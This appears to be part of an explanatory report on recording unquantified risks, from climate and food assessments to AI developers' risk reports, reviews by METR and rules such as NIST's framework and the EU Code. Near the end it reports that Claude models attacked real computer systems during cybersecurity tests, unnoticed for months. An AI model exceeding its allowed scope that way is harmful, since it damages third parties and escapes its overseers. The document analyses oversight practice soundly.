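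Vagueness can also protect the author. Nobody can prove a scientist wrong for writing that harm "cannot be excluded", but a stated probability of 1% looks bad if the harm happens, so assessors have a reason to declare a risk unquantifiable too early. Having to explain why there is no number makes this harder, but only if someone reads the explanation. In *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, the experts lacked the evidence to tell whether some welfare problems on fur farms were preventable. They called those results inconclusive and did no uncertainty analysis on them, since "inconclusive" already implied high uncertainty. That is honest, but a government can't learn from it which missing study would be most useful.

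### Grading the evidence separately

The climate panel uses two scales to deal with some of these problems. The likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome. The confidence scale, from "very low" to "very high", describes how well supported a finding is, based on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how consistent it is. Authors can therefore state their confidence in a finding that has no probability.

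The panel used both scales for sea level in its 2021 report. With very high emissions, it projected a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. It also said, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, because scientists still didn't understand some of the ways ice sheets might collapse. A city planning a flood barrier can build for the likely range and leave room to raise the barrier later. If the panel had given a single range, planners could not have seen that the upper end rested on much weaker evidence.

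The two scales are easy to confuse. "Medium confidence" sounds like a probability of about 50%, but it describes the evidence, not the chance of the event. Authors also have to judge how much evidence counts as "robust", and different teams may set different thresholds.

In their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a more detailed system, in which every important figure comes with its unit, its spread, a judgement of its reliability, and a "pedigree" that shows how scientists produced it. Experts score the pedigree on several criteria, usually from 0 to 4. For example, the amount of a pesticide on apples might score 4 for its empirical basis if laboratories have tested thousands of samples, while the share that survives cooking might score only 1 if someone inferred it from a few trials with other foods. Even if the two figures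 had equally wide ranges, an official could tell from the scores which one a new study might overturn.

The Netherlands took up the idea after a public row. In 1999 a statistician at the national institute for public health and the environment accused the institute of relying on computer models that it had not checked properly against measurements. In 2003 Dutch environmental assessors adopted guidance that included pedigree scoring.

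Pedigree scores are still judgements, and averaging them causes the same problems as averaging scores in a risk register. Benford and colleagues accept using the scores to decide which doubts to study first, but tell assessors not to combine them with a formula unless they can justify it. Assessors can then look more closely at figures with low scores, and use the lowest-scoring criterion to help choose what kind of study to commission.

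## What AI developers must record about unmeasured risks

European food assessors follow binding rules when they leave an uncertainty out of a probability estimate. AI developers work under a looser mix of voluntary frameworks, codes of practice and a few laws. Most allow a risk assessment written entirely in words, but they differ in how much the developer must explain and when it must reassess the risk.

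### What the rules ask for

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework tells organisations to start by measuring the most significant risks they have identified. Under its Measure 1.1, they should also document any risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured". *Measure*, part of NIST's playbook for the framework, suggests adding a justification.

A useful justification for skipping a test makes clear whether the company skipped it because it is expensive or because nobody has invented one. If the reason is expense, a customer or regulator could insist that the company pay for the test.

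Under Measure 3.2, organisations should consider ways of tracking risks that are hard to assess with current techniques or that have no metric yet. The playbook suggests naming the people responsible and collecting information through user research, bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults) and contact with affected communities. It also suggests documenting how often a hard-to-measure risk occurs and how severe it is before deciding whether to go ahead with the next version of a system. This makes sense for harms already happening, such as wrongly refused benefits, but an event that has never happened has no rate of occurrence, and the playbook doesn't explain what to record instead.

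NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and under revision. In August 2026 its website still described the new version as in progress, with the playbook to follow. The White House had told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. This should not affect Measures 1.1 and 3.2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a related NIST draft, open for comment until October, that helps organisations design their own tests. Organisations might use it to measure some risks that now go unmeasured.

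The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September for public-sector projects, gives teams almost no way to record a risk without a number. Teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. For impacts that they can't quantify, such as a loss of public trust, they ask experts to "assign a sensible impact score". The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 5%, so a 4% chance of catastrophe (1 × 5 = 5) ranks below a 30% chance of a fairly small problem (3 × 2 = 6). The same 4% would score 3 for likelihood in the National Risk Register. The toolkit requires an owner for each risk, but it sets no review interval and tells teams to reassess "as required", for example when the underlying model changes.

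The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. It requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The estimate can be a number, a band or a word such as "moderate". The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define them.

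Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable and how it decided to proceed. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined the explanation, such as new abilities, new uses, a serious incident or better ways of testing. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions.

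Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code, which is voluntary. But the EU AI Act requires developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the Code is one way to show that they comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply with the Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and bans them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Neither law prescribes a method for assessing risks.

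| Rule | Status | Form of the assessment | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Open, with unmeasured risks documented | Regularly, with no fixed interval |
| UK toolkit | Guidance for public bodies | Scores from 1 to 5 | As required |
| EU Code | Voluntary, but supports compliance with a law | Numbers, bands or words | Every six months for the most capable models, and after triggers |
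| California SB 53 | Law | Open | At each new release, and by default every three months for risks from internal use |

### Anthropic's verdict on automated research

Anthropic goes further than most of these rules require by publishing long reports on catastrophic risks. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. One of the risks is that AI takes over research and development, including that of AI itself, and speeds it up faster than people can cope with. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the report's reasoning at length. In the worst version of this risk, a year would bring as much progress as a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in scale.

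Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating R&D as low. It gave no probability, explaining that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". Lack of consensus is a fair reason not to publish a single figure, but Anthropic could still have published the range of its staff's estimates.

The main reason for the verdict was that the models could not yet replace Anthropic's whole research staff. Anthropic tested them on problems its staff had already solved. Its best internal model found the underlying cause of 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace the staff would score about 85%. The test leaves out problems that an earlier model already solved reliably, so the model would probably score higher on a typical day's problems. Anthropic also judged that AI was speeding up its overall progress, but by less than a factor of two. It had less evidence for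 other fields. The estimate that AI speeds up robotics research by 10%, for example, came from one interviewee.

The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which safeguards different AI abilities require. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI and not to extra computing power. Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning and plans to have several safeguards ready by the time it is met, including much stronger security and central logs of its AI development.

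Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's decisions, can request an outside review of these reports. It had not requested one when the August report came out, but METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed the R&D sections of that report and the previous one.

In February, Anthropic called the risk from automated R&D "very low", partly because of a survey about how people at the company used its models. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but its own tests also suggested that the model could not automate research. Anthropic then planned corrections, but the updated version of METR's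 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

METR's review of the August report was less favourable to Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On the same day METR released a broader study based on internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

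It is hard to tell from this whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress only 1.6 times as fast as before. But AI may already have been helping researchers in 2024 and 2025, in which case the earlier rate without AI would have been lower and the speed-up measured against it would be larger. In the same week, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks it already has.

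A risk can therefore still be rated "low" when its early warning goes off, since the warning should come before the danger. But anyone who followed only the one-word rating would have missed the most important change of the year.

Anthropic expected to revisit the verdict in a new report every three to six months, and its policy also provides for updates between reports when the risks of an individual model change. It restates its verdicts when it releases a model. With Claude Fable 5.1, for example, it kept the R&D risk at "low" because the model was still well below its human researchers and sped up their work in line with existing trends.

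### OpenAI and risks it can't rule out

OpenAI publishes its decisions about risk in the "system cards" that accompany its models. A card from July 2025 covers ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for users. Under the company's safety framework, a system that could help a novice cause severe biological harm is rated "High". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High and added the safeguards for that level. An internal safety group reviews such decisions, and outside specialists also tested the system.

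This approach doesn't require a probability, because the company acts whenever it can't confidently rule the ability out. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which OpenAI was slowing down a model because it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of ability at cyberattacks.

The drawback is that as models improve, it gets harder to rule out that they have crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was finding this increasingly difficult for its own R&D threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. If every new model triggers the precaution, the rule no longer distinguishes between them, and the company needs a higher threshold with its own tests.

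### How periodic review works

A fixed review date makes someone look at a risk again even if nothing dramatic has happened. The right interval is a compromise between testing carefully and keeping up with changes in the models. Anthropic once aimed to test its models every three months. After finishing one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months in October 2024, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. But if the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold between six-monthly reviews.

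The usual review triggers are a new model, an incident and a new way of measuring the risk. A large jump in the weekly forecasts by language models could also trigger a human review.

Triggers for reassessment can fail if a developer compares each new version only with the one before it, because the developer may never notice a gradual change. Five updates that each improve a test score by 8% together improve it by 47%, though no single update looks important. The developer should compare each new version with the model that the last full assessment covered.

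An incident also can't trigger a review if nobody notices it. In 2026 Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started checking its test records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It then cited the incidents when it raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

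Each record also needs a named owner. If a whole team is responsible for a review, everyone can assume that a colleague is doing it. The owner should have the authority to order a test or delay a release, or at least direct access to someone who has it.

Finally, developers should keep old verdicts next to the new ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered contractors had used its models for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. In its August report, Anthropic therefore changed its verdict for February from "very low" to "low". Because Anthropic kept the old verdict alongside the new one, readers can see that the first relied on safeguards that were partly missing, and they may reasonably wonder which other verdicts depend on safeguards that nobody has checked.

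### A record before and after a test

In this invented record, a developer worries that its AI agents write training code for new models faster than its staff can check it. In April it repeats an earlier test, in which staff look for 20 errors that a colleague has hidden in the agents' code.

| | 1 March | 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Within a year, we release a model with a dangerous fault because staff missed an error in code written by AI agents | Unchanged |
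| Why there is no number | This has never happened here, and our experts could not rule out any probability | Unchanged. We can estimate how many errors staff miss, but not how often a missed error makes a model dangerous |
| Evidence for | Agents now write 60% of the training code, up from 30% six months ago | With a new agent, staff missed 11 of 20 hidden errors (55%, with a 95% range of 32–77%) |
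| Evidence against | Staff missed only 3 of 20 hidden errors (15%, with a 95% range of 3–38%) | Tests before release caught 7 of the 11 missed errors |
| Owner | Head of training | Unchanged |
| Next review | 1 June | 20 May |
| Triggers | A new agent, a serious error in a released model, a better test, or more than 5 of 20 errors missed | The same, plus any error that gets past both checks in normal work |
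| Action | If staff miss more than 5 of 20 errors, we hold releases until a second team has checked the code | Releases on hold. The second team reports on 10 May |

The new agent triggered the test, and the test result triggered the action. If staff were equally good at finding both agents' errors, a difference this large between the two tests would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The developer still has no probability for the scenario, but it can see without one that its main reason for reassurance has become much weaker.

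Four of the 20 errors got past both checks. This 20% is the share of hidden errors that reach a released model. Entering it as the likelihood would be a mistake, because most such errors would probably be harmless.

If the developer had instead written "Risk: low. Staff review all code written by AI agents," it could have left both sentences unchanged on 20 April, and the second would still have been true. The useful parts of the longer record are the test result that the verdict depended on and the limit of five errors, because the developer chose both before it knew the result of the next test.

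### Whether the records lead to anything

Developers write these verdicts about their own products, and a worse verdict could delay a lucrative release. The miscounted survey answer may have been an honest mistake, but it favoured the company. Developers can also change the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was the fourth revision since February. An earlier revision clarified that the R&D threshold means a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in the productivity of researchers. Mowshowitz expects developers to adjust a threshold whenever crossing it looks harmless. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants much stronger reasons for changing a rule that is about to apply. Anthropic does at least publish every version and a log of the changes.

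The verdicts are also vague. Mowshowitz finds no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and he would lean towards "medium" for misalignment. Without a definition, readers can't tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the danger or only about which word to use, or whether METR and Anthropic mean the same thing when they both call the R&D risk "low". Even a broad range, such as "below 1% a year", would help.

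A more serious weakness is that few rules specify what must happen after a developer records a risk. NIST's playbook mentions decisions about whether to proceed but sets no limit. Signatories of the EU Code may proceed only if they consider the systemic risks acceptable, but they write their own criteria. This requirement constrains developers that have published clear criteria, but it has little effect on those whose criteria are as vague as "low".

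Outside review is the main reply to these objections, and METR's work shows that it can be more than a formality. METR found the error in the survey and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. NIST's framework is less strict on this point because it also accepts reviewers from inside the company who weren't the system's front-line developers.

The value of a review depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it removed nothing. METR saw far more data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence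 that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The public still can't see that evidence and has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement.

Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. The EU Code already works roughly this way, since the AI Office receives fuller reports than the public does. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain METR's full report. Either arrangement would let public officials check the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

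Reviews are also slow. METR published its verdict on the July models 113 days after the date it applied to, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. A developer and its reviewer could avoid some of this delay by agreeing in advance which test results would change the verdict, as in the invented record. Confirming a result would take the reviewer much less time than judging a 186-page report.
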